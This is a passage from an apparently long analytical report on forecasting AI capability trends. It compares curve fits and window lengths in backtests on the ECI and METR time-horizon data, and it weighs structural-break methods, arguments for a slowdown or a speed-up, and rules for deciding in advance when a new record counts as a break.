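| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p > 1 | A rising pace |
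| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | A pace that grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite score at date t₀ |

The first fit of each curve used at least four or five points. Epoch AI measured the forecast error for the next model and for all models released within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and chose the six-month horizon as the main test. That test includes every model released within the six months, so the average forecast lead is closer to three months.

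The reasoning split did best on the ECI, the time horizon and the math index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. A single straight line did best on WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on WeirdML's conditions, which allow five attempts and no outside tools. It adds that only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so the test had little power to detect a break.

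These conclusions held in four versions of the data: record-setters only, the main numbered releases of three companies, the best score on each day, and daily values interpolated between records. Without interpolation, more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

To test the rankings, Epoch AI dropped one observation at a time, or a tenth of the daily data, and ranked the curves again. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5 percent of these trials joined the set of best performers. In a dataset of 20 or fewer models, one such trial is enough. Several accelerating curves also forecast well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate.

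The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and math, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that other work may not have sped up as much. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, METR staff judged none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data on AI use inside two companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A curve can therefore forecast benchmark scores well but poorly predict what AI does at work.

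### Curve shape and window length

Epoch AI's test compares curve shapes and fits each one on the same expanding window, so it can't show whether 12 months of data would have produced better forecasts than 24. It still offers some evidence about windows, because it also fits a line only to reasoning models, which works like using a post-break window. For reasoning models, that line forecast better than a line fitted to all the data.

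The winning curve also benefits from hindsight. No reasoning model was public at the first ECI forecast date, in June 2024, so a forecaster could not have fitted the second line and had little reason to plan for one. The scores also rely partly on hindsight, because the time-horizon forecasts starting in January 2024 use TH1.1 values, which METR published two years later.

Epoch AI constrained the smooth curves to keep a constant pace or speed up, so only the two curves made of separate line segments can slow down. The test therefore offers little evidence against a plateau.

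None of the AI backtests described here varies the length of a rolling window, and there may be no published backtest that does. A very small one is possible with eight TH1.1 time horizons given in earlier sections: two versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. For each forecast, the table compares a line through all earlier models on this list with a line through only the three most recent of them. Errors are in doublings, and a minus sign means the forecast was too low.

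| Model under forecast | All earlier models | Latest three models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.86 | +0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.27 | +0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.78 | −0.67 |
| Root mean squared error | 0.69 | 0.62 |

The expanding window's forecasts were too low every time, because the window still contained the flat stretch after GPT-4. The short window's forecasts were too high twice and then too low. This is the usual trade-off between bias and variance, but three forecasts are too few to tell which window is better, and the list leaves out several record-setting models.

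### A backtest from early 2025

In an earlier backtest, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods of forecasting benchmark scores, using 38 models and six benchmarks. Each method started from either a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Two methods predicted the benchmark score directly. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a score with an S-shaped curve.

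One such measure was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The other, called PC-1, is the single number that best summarizes a model's scores across benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They then tested each method on the second, third and fourth groups in turn, using an expanding window. The table gives the root mean squared errors for frontier models, on a scale where 1 is a perfect benchmark score:

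| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The route from release date through PC-1 performed best in the backtest. For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used the second-best route, which goes through Elo ratings, because nearly all public frontier models had those ratings, while many lacked the benchmark scores that PC-1 requires.

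They forecast three benchmarks for January 2026. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real software problems, Cybench uses tasks from cybersecurity competitions, and RE-Bench sets machine-learning research problems on which human experts score 1. Epoch AI later reported the best results at the end of 2025, along with the median predictions from a survey of 421 people:

| Benchmark | Trend forecast | Survey median | Result |
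|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The trend forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The root mean square of these errors is about 12 points, somewhat higher than the 9.5 in the backtest. The trend was slightly more accurate than the survey on these two benchmarks but much less accurate on RE-Bench. The RE-Bench comparison is a little unfair to the trend, because Pimpale and colleagues fitted it to results from METR, which had made little effort to tune the models' tools and prompts. The result also covers only five of the seven tasks.

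Pimpale and colleagues expected AI to match the expert score on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95 percent interval from August 2025 to May 2033. AI matched it about a year earlier than their central estimate. The result fell within the interval, but that is weak evidence of the forecast's accuracy because the interval spans nearly eight years.

The backtest could not show how well the method would forecast the performance of reasoning models, because nearly all its data predated them. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because of these models. They also noted that some test periods lasted only two months, which gave little evidence of how the methods would perform over a year.

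### Detecting a doubled pace in simulated data

Real series contain few breaks, so researchers can also test their methods on artificial ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method behind the ECI and tested whether it would reveal a sudden speed-up. The test had four steps:

1. Simulate models whose ability rises along a straight line until a set date and then at least twice as fast.
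2. Generate their scores on benchmarks of steadily rising difficulty.
3. Estimate each model's ability from those scores alone.
4. Fit two lines that meet at an estimated breakpoint, and report a speed-up if the ratio of their slopes passes a threshold.

With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27 percent faster when all models sped up than when a quarter of them did. A larger speed-up made surprisingly little difference.

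This quick detection comes with a high rate of false alarms. When the simulated pace never changed, the method still reported a speed-up 38 percent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 percent depending on noise and series length. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the pace has doubled. Even if the method never misses a real doubling, an alarm would raise that chance only to about 40 percent. Ho and colleagues recommend treating alarms as a reason to investigate further.

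The method can also narrowly miss a real change. On the actual data up to late 2025, it found a speed-up of 1.95 times, below the threshold of two.

The simulation favors the method because the artificial data have exactly one sharp break, the kind of change the method is designed to detect. Epoch AI acknowledges in a post about the work that real accelerations might be more gradual. If a pace of 14 points a year doubles overnight, the index is 3.5 points above the old trend after three months. If the pace instead rises evenly to double over a year, the index is only 0.4 points above the old trend after three months, well within the error of a single score, and takes about eight and a half months to get 3.5 points ahead.

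Ho and colleagues also tested a forecast on real data by extending the frontier trend from the start of September 2024, a date they chose because reasoning models were about to appear. The forecast slightly underestimated the following year's models. This is mildly reassuring about using a straight line to forecast a year ahead, though it is only one test.

### Curves that fit the past equally well

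A backtest helps only if the candidate curves give noticeably different forecasts within the test period. The four curves that Jonas Moss fitted to TH1.1 in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* do not. Moss scored them on how well they predicted individual results left out of the fit, and the scores were nearly the same. Such a test leaves in other results from the same period, so it measures how well a curve fills gaps in the past, not how well it forecasts. The curves' average dates for reaching two much longer time horizons differ considerably:

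| Curve for ability | One-month time horizon | 125-year time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The gap between the forecast dates from the straight line and the quadratic grows from ten months to more than two and a half years. Even the first threshold, a one-month time horizon, may not show which curve is better. Its 95 percent interval runs from March 2028 to May 2029 for the straight line and from March 2027 to October 2028 for the quadratic, so a date in mid-2028 would fit both. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, but the data barely changed the estimate of that date from the initial assumption.

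A reader objected that Moss's window left out the models from 2019 to 2022, which most of the curves would probably fit badly. When Moss added the older data, the four curves still scored about the same, and all of them had trouble fitting a visible kink around 2024. Moss preferred to leave the older models out, partly because of that kink.

Later measurements are weak evidence of faster growth. Assuming a straight-line trend, Moss estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95 percent interval of 3.7 to 5.1. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported 3.6 months, just below that interval. However, their estimate uses new tasks, so it does not rule out the straight line.

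### The forecast of a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (February 2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a coming plateau was as plausible as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with a ceiling, to the time horizons of the 15 record-setting models in METR's data. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, fell on June 6, 2025. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27.37, against 339.93 for METR's exponential trend.

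This comparison is strongly biased toward the sigmoid. Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes and fitted the sigmoid to minimize those errors, whereas METR had fitted the exponential trend to minimize errors in the logarithm. When errors are measured in minutes, the result depends on the few longest horizons. An error of 18 minutes, typical for the exponential trend on this measure, would be several times GPT-4's entire horizon but small compared with the horizons of the newest models. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter, and both curves are tested on the same data they were fitted to. Ge and colleagues acknowledge all of these problems and write that they did not aim for a rigorous forecast.

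Such fits are also unreliable, according to METR, because the left side of a sigmoid looks like an exponential curve. Without clear signs of slowing, small differences in the data can produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling.

Claude Opus 4.5 soon exceeded the ceiling implied by the sigmoid. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which in this case was June 2025. On the old task suite, which Ge and colleagues used, o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes in August. The curve must have been roughly between those values in June, which implies a ceiling of about three to four and a half hours. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4.8 hours on the same suite. METR published this measurement in December 2025, but the paper's data end with a model released five days before Opus 4.5.

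The gap widened in 2026. GPT-5's horizon is 55 percent longer on TH1.1, so the equivalent ceiling there might be five to seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of about 12 hours was well above that, although its wide confidence interval includes part of that range.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, which multiplies one sigmoid for the underlying language model by another for its reasoning ability. They estimated the inflection point for reasoning at June 6, 2026. The model stays close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then levels off, so only data from the second half of the year can test it. So far there is no plateau, and the ECI record rose by 11.5 points from June to November, about twice the earlier pace. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with their capability score (R² = 0.85), so steady gains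 on the index should mean exponential growth in time horizons.

These results are strong evidence against the fitted curves but weaker evidence against the idea behind them. Ge and colleagues expect growth to continue if new breakthroughs replace exhausted ones, and they say the data alone can't predict breakthroughs. A model that allows for any number of breakthroughs is hard to test because it can explain almost any past growth.

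### How many independent tests a short record contains

A backtest with many forecast dates can look like more evidence than it is. Suppose a forecaster has a three-year record, fits a trend to the first year, and makes a six-month forecast then and at the end of each later month. This gives 19 forecasts with known outcomes. If progress is subject to an independent surprise each month, every forecast error is the sum of six surprises, and forecasts made a month apart share five of them. The average of all 19 errors is then only as precise as an average of about 3.5 independent errors.

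The same problem affects Epoch AI's April test. The table shows how many six-month periods fit between the first forecast date and the report without overlapping:

| Measure | First forecast date | Separate six-month periods |
|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | January 2024 | 4 |
| ECI | June 2024 | 3 |
| Math index | September 2024 | 3 |
| WeirdML index | January 2025 | 2 |

With so few tests, luck has a large effect on the ranking. Suppose one method has a 60 percent chance of beating another in each independent test. It would win most of three tests only 65 percent of the time, but most of 19 tests 81 percent of the time. Comparing eight curves also makes it more likely that one will come first by luck.

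Forecasting every week instead of every month would barely help, because the new test periods would overlap almost completely with the old ones. Shorter forecast horizons would give more separate tests, but a method that forecasts well one month ahead may do badly a year ahead, when errors in the slope matter more.

The four measures don't provide four independent sets of tests either, because they cover many of the same models. On the ECI, only forecasts made before September 2024 test how the curves perform when reasoning models arrive, and their six-month test periods contain the same jump. Later forecasts mostly test how well each curve follows the new trend. The ranking therefore reflects how the curves performed around one break, and is weak evidence of how they would perform around a break of a different size or kind.

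Dropping one model at a time does not solve this, since every trial still contains the same history. It can show that a ranking depends on a single model, but not how the ranking would have looked if reasoning models had arrived a year later. For the same reason, PC-1's narrow lead over Elo in the 2025 backtest (0.082 against 0.095, over at most three test periods per benchmark) is only a weak reason to prefer PC-1.

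## Forecasting when another break is likely

A backtest shows which windows worked best through past breaks, but the next break may come after the forecast date. Even a window that starts exactly at the last break can't show when the current pace will end.

A standard prediction interval leaves out the risk of another break. It allows for errors in the fitted line and scatter around it, but assumes that the same line holds throughout the forecast period. For example, Epoch AI builds the 90 percent interval around its ECI trend by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the index, then adding the scatter of models around each line. This calculation doesn't allow for a change of slope after the last observation.

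If breaks arrive at random, once every L months on average, the chance of none in the next h months is

e^(−h/L)

If breaks occur every 18 months on average, the chance of no break is 85 percent over three months, 51 percent over twelve and 26 percent over twenty-four. The main assumption behind a one-year-ahead forecast interval, that no break will occur before the forecast date, is therefore about as likely to be false as true.

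### Averaging over possible future breaks

Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2006), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, include future breaks in the forecast itself. They divide the past into regimes, which are the stretches between breaks, and use them to learn how long regimes last and how much they differ. The method has five steps:

1. Estimate the past break dates and the parameters of each regime.
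2. Treat those parameters as draws from one common distribution, and estimate its center and spread.
3. Estimate p, the chance that the current regime survives one more period.
4. Make a forecast for each possible set of future break dates, with the current parameters up to the next break and new draws from the common distribution after it.
5. Average these forecasts, weighting each by the probability of its break dates.

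If the current regime continues each period with probability p, the chance that it lasts exactly j more periods is pʲ(1 − p). The number of possible break timings grows quickly, since there are 66 ways for two breaks to fall within twelve months. The method can also average over different numbers of past breaks when that number is uncertain.

The estimate of p, the probability that the current regime continues into the next period, rises with the regime's age. In the simplest version of the model in their 2004 working paper, Pesaran and colleagues use starting values that put the average chance of a break in the next period at 1.5/(n + 2) for a regime that has lasted n periods. That is about 11 percent after 12 periods and 1.5 percent after 100.

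This approach uses data that a post-break window would discard. Data from old regimes may be little help in estimating the current slope, but they show what kinds of slope are possible. As the forecast horizon grows, a new break becomes more likely, and the forecast moves from the current regime toward the average of all regimes.

Pesaran and colleagues tested the method on the interest rate of three-month US Treasury bills. They found six breaks in monthly data from 1947 to 1997, then forecast each of the next 60 months. The root mean squared error was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.00 for a five-year rolling window, 2.04 for exponential weights with γ = 0.95 and 2.06 for the full sample. However, all 60 forecasts start from December 1997, and the clearest gains came when rates fell after 2000, so the result is closer to one successful forecast than to 60 independent ones.

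They add that parameters from the last regime are enough when that regime contains many observations and a new break is very unlikely. Neither condition holds for AI capabilities.

### Windows from calm periods

The same test shows that estimating from a calm period can make a forecast's range too narrow. Shocks to the interest rate were small in the last regime, from July 1989 to December 1997, so a forecast based on that regime alone had a narrow range. In 2001 and 2002, the actual rate fell in the outer 10 percent of that forecast's predicted distribution about two thirds of the time. It never fell in the outer 10 percent when the forecast allowed for future breaks.

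The Bank of England relied on the thirty fairly calm years described earlier. In February 2022, as Pesaran and Smith recount, it forecast inflation of 5.5 percent for the first quarter of 2023, but actual inflation was 10.2 percent. Other central banks made similar errors. A longer window would not have predicted the shocks, but it would have included earlier periods of high inflation, which would have supported a wider forecast interval.

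A forecaster can estimate the slope from a recent window and set the width of the forecast interval from a longer record. Past forecast errors can help set that width if some of the forecasts spanned a break.

### What two or three regimes can teach

The ECI has at most two well-supported breaks since GPT-4's release in March 2023: the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 and the disputed speed-up of late 2025. Two breaks in 44 months means one every 22 months on average. If breaks arrive at random, a 95 percent interval for the true average runs from one every six months to one every fifteen years. The chance of a year without a break could then be anywhere from 14 to 94 percent.

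The spread of slopes is just as uncertain. The slopes for non-reasoning and reasoning models, 6 and 14 points a year, have a standard deviation of 5.7. If slopes follow a normal distribution, the 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation runs from 2.5 to 180. Counting late 2025 as another break gives three slopes, about 6, 13 and 21 points a year, and narrows the interval to between 4 and 47. That is still too wide to be much use, and it leaves out the error in estimating each slope.

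The data show that breaks happen and that one at least doubled the pace, but the forecaster has to judge how often future breaks will occur, the likely range of new slopes, and whether there is any reason to expect a change in one direction. Pesaran and colleagues had to make such choices even with seven regimes. Their results were robust to most starting assumptions, but when they assumed too little variation between regimes, the estimates for all regimes clustered around the average.

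Knowing what causes breaks can guide these judgements. Pesaran and colleagues suggest letting the chance of a break depend on outside factors, such as the likelihood of an oil-price shock. For AI, such factors might include the growth of computing power and the share of research that AI does.

### The argument for a slowdown

In early 2026, some forecasters expected the faster time-horizon trend to slow in 2026 or 2027. They attributed its speed to reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. RL began with a small share of training compute, so companies could expand it much faster than their total compute. If RL used 1 percent of training compute and its share grew tenfold a year, it would use all training compute after two years and could then grow only as fast as the total.

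The argument has four premises: RL caused most of the speed-up, its share of compute will soon be large, total compute will not grow faster, and no other source of progress will replace it.

Progress did not speed up on WeirdML, which companies have not focused on in training, and this suggests that RL mattered. However, Epoch AI notes that within a few months of the heavier use of RL, two related changes also occurred. Models began to write out their reasoning, and companies gave them more compute for answering. The data can't separate the effects of these three changes.

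The premise about total compute has held up so far. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. RL's share of compute is harder to check. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic showed METR its training compute in each domain but had the right to redact such figures.

The predicted slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, not the seven months to which the trend was supposed to return, and the ECI record was above its earlier trend. This casts doubt on the premise that nothing would replace RL, though the forecast runs through 2027 and could still prove right. Some who expected a slowdown had named AI-assisted research as a possible replacement.

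### The argument for a further speed-up

By late 2026, the main argument for expecting even faster progress had become that better AI models do more research, which produces better models. This argument holds only if AI caused much of the recent speed-up, its contribution keeps growing, and neither scarce compute nor harder problems cancel the gain.

Cotra estimates how large that contribution must already be if AI has doubled Anthropic's pace. Capabilities grow through more training compute and better methods. If compute growth hasn't changed, methods must be improving two to three times as fast. Testing ideas also takes compute, and if labor and experimental compute matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labor. Effective labor must therefore have risen four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic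 staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

By the same reasoning, AI's contribution must keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore examines each link in the loop. The link with the strongest evidence is that better models supply much more research labor. This labor doubled the pace of progress without faster growth in compute, which rules out the view that compute strictly limits research, though it may become a limit later. The evidence that more research effort produces better models has become only a little stronger. Davidson thinks compounding progress is more likely than before but "still could go either way".

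Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check that finding because of the redactions. Naam offers evidence against rapid compounding. The length of real tasks that AI could do inside OpenAI at an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolated time horizons implied. If research is more like those tasks than like benchmarks, AI's contribution may be growing more slowly than the ECI.

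Even forecasters who had modeled this loop did not expect the speed-up so soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's report that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up at least that large by November was below 4 percent in their most aggressive model-based forecast.

They then forecast when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Extending the recent pace in a simple model gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. A fuller model that included further automation gave a median of February 2027.

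The record so far supports the argument for a speed-up, but a slowdown could follow if AI-assisted research raises the pace until compute becomes the limit. A forecast for late 2027 should therefore allow for a change in either direction.

### A twelve-month forecast of the ECI

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict the ECI score of a record-setting model released on November 9, 2027, a year after Claude Fable 5.2. The data are the record-setters in Epoch AI's September 2026 dataset plus Fable 5.2's score of 174. They leave out records set between June and November, including GPT-6 Astra's 169. They also mix two versions of the index, though Bogaart and colleagues say the revision moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

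The first step is to choose windows and fit a line to each. The intervals allow for scatter and errors in the line, but not for errors in the scores.

| Window starts with | Reason | Models | Points a year | Forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Guards against reacting to temporary changes | 19 | 14.3 | 182.5 | 175–190 |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | First reasoning model | 14 | 15.6 | 185.5 | 181–190 |
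| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | METR's date for Anthropic's speed-up | 8 | 20.8 | 193.7 | 189–198 |

The shortest window has the narrowest interval because its eight scores happen to lie close to a line. But its forecast depends heavily on Fable 5.2. Without that model, the slope falls to 18.3 points a year and the forecast falls to 189.2.

**Step 2** is to average the forecasts from the windows with equal weights, which gives 187.2. Equal weights are an assumption, because no backtest is long enough to rank these windows. If each window's line is equally likely to be right, the 90 percent interval runs from 178 to 196.

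**Step 3 adds the chance of a break.** We assume one break every 18 months on average, slightly more often than in the record since GPT-4, which gives a 49 percent chance of at least one during the year. For simplicity, we count at most one break and assume it is equally likely to fall at any time in the year.

**Step 4: draw the new slope from past regimes.** Assume a normal distribution with a mean of 13.3 and a standard deviation of 7.5 points a year, which match the three past slopes of 6, 13 and 21. If r is the fraction of the year left after the break, the forecast changes by

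r × (new slope − old slope)

For example, a fall from 21 to 6 points a year with six months left would lower the final score by 7.5 points.

**Step 5: combine the cases by their probabilities.**

| Forecast for November 2027 | Average | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Single line from September 2024 | 185.5 | 181–190 |
| Same line with a possible break | 184.9 | 178–191 |
| Three windows | 187.2 | 178–196 |
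| Three windows with a possible break | 186.4 | 176–196 |

The final interval is more than twice as wide as the one from the single line, mostly because of uncertainty about the window. The possible break adds less width because it would affect only half a year on average, and because the past slopes include slow ones that lower the forecast. Over two years, a possible break would matter more because its probability rises to 74 percent and its effects have longer to build up.

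The forecast also depends on the assumed slopes. A forecaster who expects AI-assisted research to speed progress further might center the new slope on 30 points a year, which gives an average forecast of about 190 and an interval from 179 to 203. Centering it on 6 points a year, the pace before reasoning models, lowers the average to about 185 and the bottom of the interval to roughly the current record.

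### Deciding in advance what counts as a break

When Fable 5.2 came out, Epoch AI's September trend line was at 167.9, and the top of its 90 percent interval was about 173.9. The new record of 174 was six points above the line but almost exactly at the edge of the interval. If a rule declared a break whenever a score left the interval, its result here would have depended on rounding.

Such a rule would also give frequent false alarms. Even without a break, one score in twenty should exceed the upper limit. With seven records a year, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 30 percent if the scores are independent. Bogaart and colleagues rightly call Fable's score "just one data point".

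A high score from one company can also have several causes. When Claude Mythos Preview scored above trend in April, Todd noted that Anthropic might have caught up after lagging on the index. It might also have made an unusually large, one-time increase in training compute. Either explanation could apply to Fable 5.2. Requiring high scores from a second company guards against both.

A forecaster can already write down what each interpretation of the 174 implies. The table extends Epoch AI's September line by six months, with "steeper" taken to mean twice the old slope from November on.

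| Reading of Fable 5.2's score | Expected frontier score, May 2027 |
|---|---|
| Outlier above an unchanged trend | 175 |
| Lasting jump, old slope | 181 |
| Start of a steeper trend | 188 |

One possible rule takes the best model that each of the two leading companies releases between April and June 2027 and averages the two models' scores. If the average is below 178, the forecaster keeps the old trend. If it is between 178 and 184.5, the forecaster raises the trend's level but keeps its slope. If it is above 184.5, the forecaster starts a new estimation window in November 2026. Each cutoff is midway between the predictions of the two options it separates.

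The rule should count these models whether or not they set records. The old trend line doesn't reach 174 until mid-April, so any new point in a record-only series before then would be an unusually high score. The forecaster should also keep a fixed list of the models used to fit the September line. If Epoch revises the index again, the forecaster can refit the line to the same models' new scores, so that the revision doesn't look like a break.

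A rule also needs to specify how sure the forecaster must be, as Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration shows. According to Brinsa, the company thought its private estimate of just below two was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Anthropic later wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company already had.

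METR's estimate of 1.9 and the interval that Bot Mutiny reports for it imply roughly a 40 percent chance that the speed-up exceeds two. A rule that requires the best estimate to exceed two would not trigger, but a rule that requires only a 25 percent chance of exceeding two would. The lower threshold makes sense for a safety policy if missing a real acceleration is much worse than a false alarm. A forecaster choosing a window can wait for stronger evidence and meanwhile give the steeper line some weight in the average.
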